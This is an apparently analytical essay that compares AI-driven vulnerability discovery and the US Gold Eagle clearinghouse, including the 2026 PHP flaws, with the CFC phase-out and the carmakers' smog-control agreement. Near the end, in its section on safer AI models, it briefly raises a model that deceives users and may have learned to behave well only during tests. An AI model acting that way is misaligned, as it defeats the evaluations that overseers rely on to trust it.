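In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software before such models became common. Companies in this programme, Project Glasswing, reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in one month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. Some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades.

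On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The clearinghouse was to prevent duplicate scanning of software, confirm which flaws were real, and coordinate repairs. The order provided no new money for repairs. Its only instruction about grants was for the budget office to see whether existing programmes could fund people developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities.

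Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, twelve days late. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that had already been coordinating such reports. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Intake.** A researcher or company submits the flaw through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows anonymous reports. The reporter receives a reference number, and the report waits as "Pending", as CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains. CERT/CC is the university's team of coordinators.
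2. **Validation and removal of duplicates.** Gold Eagle's software helps to screen out reports that are wrong or repeat earlier ones. A report that passes becomes a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).
3. **Contact with the software's maker.** Under CISA's usual procedure, an analyst puts the researcher in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess how serious it is, as Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes.
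4. **Repair.** Officials and industry engineers decide which flaws are most urgent. The maker, or the volunteers who maintain free software, write a correction called a patch.
5. **Disclosure.** The coordinators publish the flaw and the remedy, ideally once users can get the patch. Until then everyone involved keeps the details secret, an arrangement known as an embargo.
6. **Installation.** Each organisation that uses the software installs the patch, or doesn't.

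Officials have given different impressions of how much of this work Gold Eagle itself does. At the launch, a White House official said that industry and government engineers were working together to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A month later, CISA described a software capability for receiving reports, validating them and removing duplicates, which covers only the first two steps. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called it "a coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes", as quoted in Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026).

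### Too few people to make the repairs

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. Her best evidence is Anthropic's public dashboard, which showed that software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws, about 6 per cent. She complained that the dashboard had been out of date since May, so the true figure may have been higher.

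More discoveries can lead to fewer repairs. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program have 600 hours a month, and need one hour to check a report and ten to repair a real flaw. They receive 300 reports, of which 100 describe real and separate flaws. Checking takes 300 hours, and they repair 30 flaws in the time left. If AI tools double the number of reports to 600, checking takes all their time and they repair nothing.

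If a clearinghouse does the checking and passes on only the 200 real flaws, the volunteers can repair 60 a month. That is far better than none, but the backlog still grows by 140 a month. Removing duplicates and false reports is therefore worth doing, as Moussouris agrees, but the backlog will keep growing unless someone also adds hours for repair.

There may also be too few people to check the reports. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size. If so, reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, the head of the security company Chainguard, thinks checking is becoming less of a problem because organisations have got better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maintainers first, and to go to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination.

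Critics also question why the Treasury is in charge. Alex Stamos, a security executive, wants the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress gave that agency the job and the administration then cut the agency back. Several private clearinghouses opened at about the same time as Gold Eagle, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Athena at Chainguard. Chainguard is Lorenc's company, and Moussouris advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities, so neither is disinterested. Their criticism that Gold Eagle has too few people to fix flaws is still persuasive, because the order did little to provide more.

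Gold Eagle cannot compel private companies to install patches. A separate CISA directive does set deadlines for federal agencies, as short as three days for critical flaws. Outside government, organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch after a flaw becomes public, according to Verizon figures in Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won't stop breaches on its own* (2026). The security company Mandiant found in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed. If both figures applied to the same flaw, half the affected organisations would be at risk for at least 50 days.

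Many break-ins would still happen even if software were patched instantly, because exploited vulnerabilities accounted for only 31 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied. The rest began in other ways, such as through a badly configured cloud service.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, CISA answers that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and will adapt its tools as the number of reports grows. The White House emphasises that the clearinghouse saves defenders from scanning for the same flaws twice. Both replies to the charge of duplication are sensible, but neither covers what happens when a company ignores a good warning.

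### The PHP flaws, August to October 2026

About 71 per cent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. The PHP Foundation, which looks after it, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

The foundation had early warning of the problem. In 2024 a German public agency paid for a security audit of PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says a limited budget restricted the audit to the most critical parts of the code. A developer working through the findings noticed that PHP could behave dangerously when it ran out of memory. Nobody had yet shown how to exploit this, so clearer problems took priority. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the episode, explains that every proposed repair had drawbacks, and that some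 would have broken existing programs or made websites easier to crash. The security team wanted consensus but could not agree on a repair, so its work stalled.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif, a security company, begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports that attackers could use the memory problem to take over a server; OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
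| 24 August and 18 September | Wiz, another security company, and then OpenAI report further ways to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon's cloud business sees an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak; PHP brings the patch forward by a day; Calif accidentally publishes a video of an attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard releases corrected software more than six hours early |
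| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patch |
| 30 October | Earliest known attacks on security gateways made by Check Point |
| 19 November | PHP fixes 18 more flaws, seven of them critical |

The researchers used AI models, including Claude Mythos, to help check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and decided on the repair. The patch came 71 days after Calif's report and fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password.

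The embargo broke down in its last day. Software distributors had received the patch in advance so that their customers could install it at the same moment as everyone else, but Chainguard, one of the companies offering to coordinate disclosure for others, released it early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the foundation's complaint that this let attackers study the patch before other users could get it. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Tom's Hardware describes the early release as an accident.

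Attackers were scanning for the PHP flaws within hours. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not patch quickly to consider taking their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice.

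Many owners could not simply install the new version. Nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. The project published fixes for some of these versions, but owners had to build the software themselves or wait for a supplier to do it. On 19 November, four weeks after the patch, more than half of the 50 million servers at risk still lacked it, according to data from the security company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

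The damage so far seems modest by comparison. Three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), and some experts thought the danger had been overblown. One reason is that the attack is harder to carry out on a real website than in a demonstration. Some cases were serious, though. Suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and the attacks on Check Point's gateways involved destructive tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

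As with Y2K, the low number of known failures could mean that the warnings worked or that the threat was small. The PHP case is a slightly better test, because more than half the servers stayed unpatched and most of them apparently went the first month without a break-in. That counts against the most alarming predictions. But successful intruders try to stay hidden, so the count of known break-ins may rise.

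A clearinghouse could have matched Calif's report with OpenAI's, but it would neither have chosen between flawed repairs in 2024 nor paid developers to test them. The foundation has since called the delay a structural failure and is changing its rules so that developers can decide by majority vote. In May it had announced a new Ecosystem Security Team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for free software. PHP's existing security team, which had stalled over the repair, has published 15 vulnerabilities since July and dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports.

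### Temporary legal cover and an open letter

Officials launching Gold Eagle said it depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the 2015 law that protects companies when they share technical details of threats. Congress originally passed the law for ten years, then let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned at the launch that Congress had authorised the law's protections only until 30 September 2026. A White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

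The 1998 disclosure law was also temporary, but it covered statements made until July 2001, well after the deadline, so it protected companies throughout the repairs. A company deciding in August 2026 whether to report an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle could count on about six weeks of protection. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that companies needed clearer assurance that a voluntary report would not be used against them.

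Companies also have reason to worry about the security of their reports. A database of unpatched flaws is an attractive target, and Moussouris suggests that a hacker would rather break into the one organisation that holds it than into a thousand others. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to pass on flaws without leaking them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for a larger, coordinated effort to strengthen defences in an open letter, saying that there was only limited time to do so. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* summarises the proposals, which include wider access to AI tools for defenders. The signatories want governments to share intelligence and fund defence, and AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major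 incidents, along with money and training.

But the signatories made no specific commitments and set no deadlines, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window To Counter*. Some of them sell the models that make both attack and defence cheaper. These companies did not write most of the faulty software, but they could pay for some of its repair without waiting for the government.

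### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

A weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, whatever language the program is written in, while a flaw in PHP affects only programs that use PHP. The encryption weakness can remain even if programmers have made no mistakes.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They have not named the algorithms or released their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier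 than they had intended.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

Replacing old encryption resembles the Y2K repair in several ways. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in equipment it bought from others, and test that nothing stops working after the change. Both ends of a connection also need to support the new methods. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken, so replacing it late does not protect messages already sent.

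The government had begun this work before the announcement. A draft timetable from the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024 would have allowed some older cryptographic methods until 2035, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a faster change in federal systems. R Street Institute's *The Certification Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the government is slowing its own progress through the way it certifies cryptographic products. If so, the shortage is again in the slow work that follows a discovery, in this case testing and approving replacements.

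Secrecy also makes coordination harder. In December 2026 a company cannot tell whether it uses the weakened algorithms, because the discoverers have not named them, whereas in 1998 any company could check whether its own code stored years as two digits. The discoverers have good reasons for withholding the names, but an official who asks a hospital to spend money on the problem must also ask it to trust a warning it cannot check.

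### What a fixed date and self-interest supplied

A manager in 1998 knew when the date fault would occur and could plan backwards from it. Delaying the work had no benefit, because the deadline was fixed. The company would also suffer directly if it could not send bills or pay its staff.

A company may delay an urgent patch because others would bear most of the losses from a break-in. Suppose that installing the patch today, instead of during next week's scheduled maintenance, would cost the company $20,000 in lost sales. Waiting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in that would cost the company $5 million and its customers $50 million. The company's expected loss from waiting is only $5,000, so it waits, even though the combined expected loss to the company and its customers is $55,000. Usually no break-in follows, which makes waiting easier the next time.

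Koskinen could announce which industries were behind without helping anyone to attack them, but publishing a list of unpatched power companies now would be reckless. Officials could instead publish how long each industry takes to install urgent patches. Moussouris recommends measuring this before and after a programme starts. Without such figures, nobody will know whether Gold Eagle made a difference.

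The Y2K work also ended. The council closed in 2000, and companies no longer needed the extra programmers. By contrast, PHP's developers released fixes for 18 more flaws four weeks after their emergency, and AI models will keep finding others. A short mobilisation could clear a backlog, but maintainers will need a steady income after it ends.

Governments can recreate some of the pressure to repair software that the approach of 2000 created. CISA's three-day rule gives federal agencies a deadline, and legislators could set similar deadlines for water companies or hospitals. Moussouris proposes making commercial software vendors liable for flaws in their products, which would shift some of the customers' $50 million loss to a company able to prevent it. But a hospital that rushes a patch may break equipment its patients need, and it may rank its risks differently from a bank, so a national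 deadline would need exceptions. Liability would do little for PHP, whose maintainers have almost no money to lose. The companies that depend on such software, or the government, would have to pay people to repair it.

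## Phasing out a product with its makers' help

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could not repair their product and go on selling it, as a software company can, because the hazard lay in the chemical itself. CFCs are stable, non-toxic, non-flammable and cheap, and by the 1970s companies were using them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability let CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could then destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

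In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the US Senate that American satellites had measured the same air, but their computers had discarded readings so far below the predicted range (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Governments signed the protocol, the first treaty to limit CFCs worldwide, in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs had caused the loss.

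### The cap and what held it in place

The treaty capped how much each member country could produce and consume. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. For example, a country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which has a weight of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, would have a weighted total of 1,400 tonnes. A 50 per cent cut would leave it 700. It could halve its use of both, or give up CFC-113 and cut CFC-12 by only 30 per cent. Companies could therefore start wherever substitution was easiest.

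The first limits were modest. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) calls the strategy "start and strengthen".

| Agreed at | CFC limits for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, a 20 per cent cut from 1993, a 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

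Developing countries had until 2010. Members also lengthened the list of controlled chemicals, from 8 to more than 90 by Benedick's count.

A cap on members alone would have given producers a reason to move to countries outside the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* therefore required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from those countries, starting on 1 January 1990. Later rules banned exports to them too. Each new member made staying out less attractive, because outsiders had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs.

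Some uses still had no substitute at the deadline. A government could ask to exempt a stated quantity if the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no feasible alternative or recycled supply existed. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. Exemptions expired, so a company could not rely on one to keep an old product on sale. A few hard cases remain. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a related fire-fighting gas taken from old stocks, because they have no effective alternative, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

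Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that a rich man's problem needed a rich man's solution. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' extra cost of switching. But they refused to make their companies license the new technology, so a refrigerator factory in India could re-equip with a grant and might still have to buy its refrigerant from one of the big Western producers.

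### What the engineers knew

To tighten the cap sensibly, governments needed to know which uses companies could give up next. Most of the people who knew, for example, whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs worked for the companies that did the cleaning. In 1989 the members set up a technology panel with committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, on which engineers from industry served alongside academics and officials. For each use, the committees assessed whether a substitute existed, what it cost and how soon factories could adopt it.

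For circuit boards, the answer changed quickly. Electronics companies had argued that they could not do without CFC-113, and the American military, their largest customer, required it. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other companies changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. Once one manufacturer had a working method, it was hard for engineers from other manufacturers to tell a committee that none existed. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

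Electronics companies had no CFCs to sell, and the solvent was a tiny part of their costs. They also gained from the panel's work. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the panels with much of the treaty's later speed, partly because engineers who served on them learned how to solve their own companies' problems.

An engineer might also favour an employer's product. The main safeguard was that the panel had a narrow job. Under its terms of reference, in UNEP's *Annex V*, it gives the treaty's members technical and economic information but does not recommend policy or judge national plans. Rivals and customers also sat on the same committees and could challenge a self-serving claim. Detailed guidelines on conflicts of interest came only in 2012, two years after the last general deadline for CFCs. Panel members now publish yearly declarations of interest. In one,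 a co-chair discloses frequent consultancy work for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. Disclosure lets readers discount an expert's advice, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

### DuPont, 1974 to 1995

DuPont, which had built the wartime plutonium works for a one-dollar fee, was the world's largest CFC producer, with half the American market and about a quarter of the world market. In the mid-1970s it promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it said the science was too weak to justify regulation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), it joined other producers in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results.

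Consumers reacted before the government did. The household-products company Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, other companies followed, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. According to Smith (1998), DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to oppose further controls. When new computer models predicted less ozone loss, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

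In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a worldwide limit on emissions, although it still saw no immediate hazard. It added that, given an incentive, substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years.

DuPont was not yet offering to stop making CFCs when its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators on 4 March 1988. He told them that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, in a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical case study from Greenpeace. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont adopted the goal of phasing out CFCs completely. CFCs were then bringing the company $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

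Multinational Monitor (1990) dismissed DuPont's promise as mostly public relations, because it had no timetable and depended on alternatives being available. The criticism was partly fair. In January 1990 DuPont testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). Yet by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said the US government had asked it to.

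### Why DuPont changed course

DuPont said it had followed the science, and the timing of events in March 1988 supports that. Its scientist Mac McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and he and a colleague recommended the phase-out. An executive later testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week.

But science alone doesn't explain the change in 1986, when DuPont was still saying that the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Its scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, but the company had fought regulation despite earlier forecasts of serious loss. Not every producer changed its position immediately after the 1988 findings, either. Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out only that December, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut.

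The expectation of regulation better explains DuPont's position in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, report that the CFC division's environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. After the American ban on aerosols, European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and US producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. A treaty would bind the European companies too.

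The companies also stood to profit from the substitutes, which they expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. In a made-up example, a company sells 100,000 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 3 per cent as profit, or $3 million. After a ban, it sells half as much of a substitute at $6,000 a tonne and keeps 10 per cent, or $30 million. Its customers may hardly notice, because if a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, the substitute adds only $5 to the price. But few customers will choose to pay more while the CFC remains on sale, which is why DuPont had given up on substitutes in the early 1980s.

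DuPont spent more on research into substitutes when regulation looked more likely. According to Smith, it spent nothing in the early 1980s and $5 million around 1985. Falkner gives more than $30 million for 1988 and more than $45 million for 1989, after governments had signed the treaty. Their figures for the late 1970s conflict, with Smith giving $3 million to $4 million a year and Falkner about $70 million over five years. Two facts count against profit as DuPont's motive. CFCs made up only 2 per cent of its sales, and the rewards were smaller than it had hoped, as electronics companies stopped buying and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

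Regulation and profit are hard to separate here, because regulation created the market for substitutes. Most likely, the two together changed DuPont's position in 1986, and the findings of March 1988 then brought forward a phase-out its managers already expected. CFCs were barely profitable and DuPont had something better to sell, so its experience does not show that a company will give up a profitable product because its scientists find a danger.

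### Testing the substitutes together

Before companies could put a new chemical in kitchens and cars, they had to find out whether it was poisonous. Thirteen producers from around the world set up two joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988, one to test the candidate chemicals for toxicity and the other to study their environmental effects. Membership later grew to seventeen.

The testing suited cooperation because several companies wanted to make the same few chemicals, and the results of a study on rats don't depend on who pays for it. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, thirteen companies working alone would spend $65 million to get the same results. The companies still kept their manufacturing methods to themselves and competed to reach the market first. DuPont planned to start commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading refrigerant, a few months before its British rival ICI.

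The members also had a reason to want accurate results, which carmakers had lacked in their joint research on smog. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factories wants to know first whether the chemical it plans to make is toxic. In 1991 the toxicity programme reported that one substitute, HCFC-123, caused benign tumours in male rats, and DuPont cut its recommended exposure limit by 90 percent.

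### What happened to CFCs and to the ozone layer

UN figures show that world consumption of CFCs, weighted for ozone damage, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 35,000 in 2006. Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

The ozone layer recovers slowly because some CFCs last more than a century. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates, which assume that current policies continue. The next assessment is due at the end of December 2026.

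The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be misleading. The 2025 hole was small, but unusual weather made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres. A NASA researcher estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been roughly 3 million to 5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

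### Costs and failures

DuPont invested more than $500 million in alternatives. Many were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone. But HFCs can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Others were HCFCs, which still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Scientists had warned by 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon prove unacceptable. Falkner writes that officials and companies largely ignored such warnings because they wanted replacements quickly.

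Household refrigerators could also use hydrocarbons as refrigerants, which neither deplete ozone nor warm the climate much. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used them, and by 1996 hydrocarbons had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States, and the refrigeration industry's close ties to the chemical companies had made it slow to consider them anywhere. Experts drawn from an industry may know its current technology well but overlook alternatives to it.

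Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016, in an amendment signed in Kigali, Rwanda. The amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The treaty has still helped the climate overall, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. Its original controls may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, IISD reports.

Some companies broke the rules. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although production should have ended in 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase came from eastern China, where factories were using the banned gas to make insulating foam. The treaty's technology panel set up a task force to investigate (TEAP 2019). Emissions dropped quickly once the findings were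 public and China had tightened enforcement. The foam factories bought chemicals but did not make them, so more expensive substitutes gave them a reason to cheat.

A legal loophole may do more lasting damage. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and thought this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann (2026) puts the leakage at 3.6 per cent and estimates that it could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. If use had stayed level and only 0.5 per cent had escaped, these emissions would be roughly a nineteenth of what they are. The treaty's members postponed a decision on the problem at their November 2025 meeting.

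Money is also getting tighter. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, as reported in VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is little more than half the lower estimate and 28 per cent less than the fund received for the previous three years.

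### Is a safer AI model a substitute?

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so negotiators could reach most of the supply by dealing with a few firms. Officials could count the product in tonnes, and scientists could check the totals against measurements of the air. The same companies could also make the replacements. The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty also controls, suggests how much it mattered that producers could profit from the alternatives. Methyl bromide's makers stood to gain little from them, and they and American farmers fought the ban. In 2005, the year industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

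AI meets some of these conditions. A few frontier developers dominate the market, and each could sell a safer model to its existing customers. If the safer model costs more or does less, customers may ignore it while the riskier one is on sale, as they ignored CFC substitutes in the early 1980s. A rule that took the riskier model off the market could change that. The developer with the best safety technology might campaign for the rule, in what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

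Measurement is much harder for AI. Nobody can express a model's danger in tonnes, and no instrument can check a developer's report from outside the way air samples exposed the foam factories. Officials can measure the computing power used to train a model, but this is a better guide to what the model can do than to the harm it will cause.

Nobody buying a refrigerator wanted the chlorine in it, but a company that buys an AI model to find flaws in its own software is paying for the same ability that an attacker would use, and a model without it would be no substitute. The comparison works better for faults that no customer wants, such as a tendency to deceive the user. A developer could profitably sell a model without that fault and support a ban on models that have it. But chemists could tell from the formula of HFC-134a that it contained no chlorine, whereas a model that passes every test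 for deception may only have learned to behave well during tests.

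## Joint safety research that producers steered or slowed

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had a more expensive product to sell in their place, but American carmakers in the 1950s saw no similar reward in cleaner exhaust. A device to control emissions would raise the price of a car without making it faster or better-looking. In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had found that sunlight turns petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into smog, which made cars a main suspected cause of the smog in Los Angeles. When Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, went to Detroit to press for control devices, a senior official at one of the companies asked him whether they would sell more cars.

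### The carmakers' promise

The companies handed the problem to their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members made 99 per cent of American cars, trucks and buses. On 1 July 1955 they signed an agreement to share their exhaust-control patents without royalties. If one company bought an outsider's patent for more than $300, any other could use it by paying a share of the cost, and if one negotiated a royalty, the others could have the same rate. An outside inventor therefore faced something close to a single buyer.

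Sharing patents can be lawful and useful, as it was in the wartime pools. The problem was the understandings the companies added. In 1955 their patent committee recorded the view that no company should gain a competitive advantage by solving the smog problem. In January 1958 their engineering chiefs voted to announce any device together and adopt it on the same date. These details come from a confidential Justice Department memo that recommended criminal charges. Representative Phillip Burton obtained the memo and printed it in the Congressional Record (1971).

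Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are four carmakers and that developing a clean exhaust costs $10 million. A company that offers it a year before the others earns an extra $15 million, and each of its three rivals loses $5 million. Every company then has a reason to develop it first, or at least to keep up. Now suppose all four promise to share the invention and install it on the same day. The inventor would spend $10 million without winning any customers from companies that did nothing. Each company does best by spending as little as possible until the government forces it to act.

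Chrysler came close to breaking the promise. It had found it could clean up its exhaust largely by adjusting the carburettor and ignition. In 1961 one of its engineers told a DuPont manager that the other carmakers would punish Chrysler if it sought California's approval alone. It applied anyway in 1963, and sold about 1,000 of the cleaner cars to Los Angeles County in 1964. Ford's president complained that Chrysler was getting the publicity and the sales "while giving up nothing". By February 1964 a Chrysler official had assured Ford that Chrysler wanted only a cooperative effort.

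Nobody knows how much progress the promise prevented. Most drivers did not want to pay for cleaner exhaust, and a General Motors research manager thought that only a law could make the work profitable, so the companies might have done little even if they had competed. But Los Angeles County's order showed that moving first could bring some reward, and the promise removed that reward.

### What the government alleged, and what it proved

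The Justice Department filed a civil suit against the association and the four largest carmakers in January 1969. One of its main examples was a valve that sent unburned fuel from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back to be burned. Leaks from the crankcase caused about a quarter of a car's pollution. The valve added $5 to $10 to the price of a car, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and armies had used it before the Second World War to keep dirt out of engines. General Motors discovered in 1959 that the valve also cut pollution. The companies extended their agreement to cover such devices, then fitted the valve to 1961 models in California and to 1963 models everywhere else.

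The other main example concerned the exhaust itself. A 1959 California law required controls on new cars about a year after the state approved any two devices. In March 1964 the carmakers announced that they aimed to meet the requirement with their 1967 models. A confidential Ford memo from June shows the company preparing to be ready for 1966 but recommends keeping 1967 as "our public posture". On 17 June California approved four devices from companies outside the car industry. By 12 August the carmakers had promised controls on their 1966 models, using their own systems.

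| Allegation | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The companies shared patents without royalties | The signed agreement | A judge held in 1973 that this was not illegal in itself |
| They agreed on common dates for announcing and installing devices | Committee minutes and grand jury testimony | Never tried |
| They delayed the crankcase valve outside California by at least a year | Ford and General Motors papers showing that 1962 was feasible | Never tried |
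| They misled California about 1966 models | Ford's June 1964 memo | Never tried |
| They boycotted outside inventors | Carmakers bought none of the four approved devices | The memo's own authors thought the evidence too weak |

Prosecutors wrote the memo and chose the passages that supported charges. A grand jury heard evidence for 18 months and returned no indictment. The government settled the civil suit in October 1969, before any trial, and the companies admitted nothing. In March 1970 the Supreme Court affirmed the approval of the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*.

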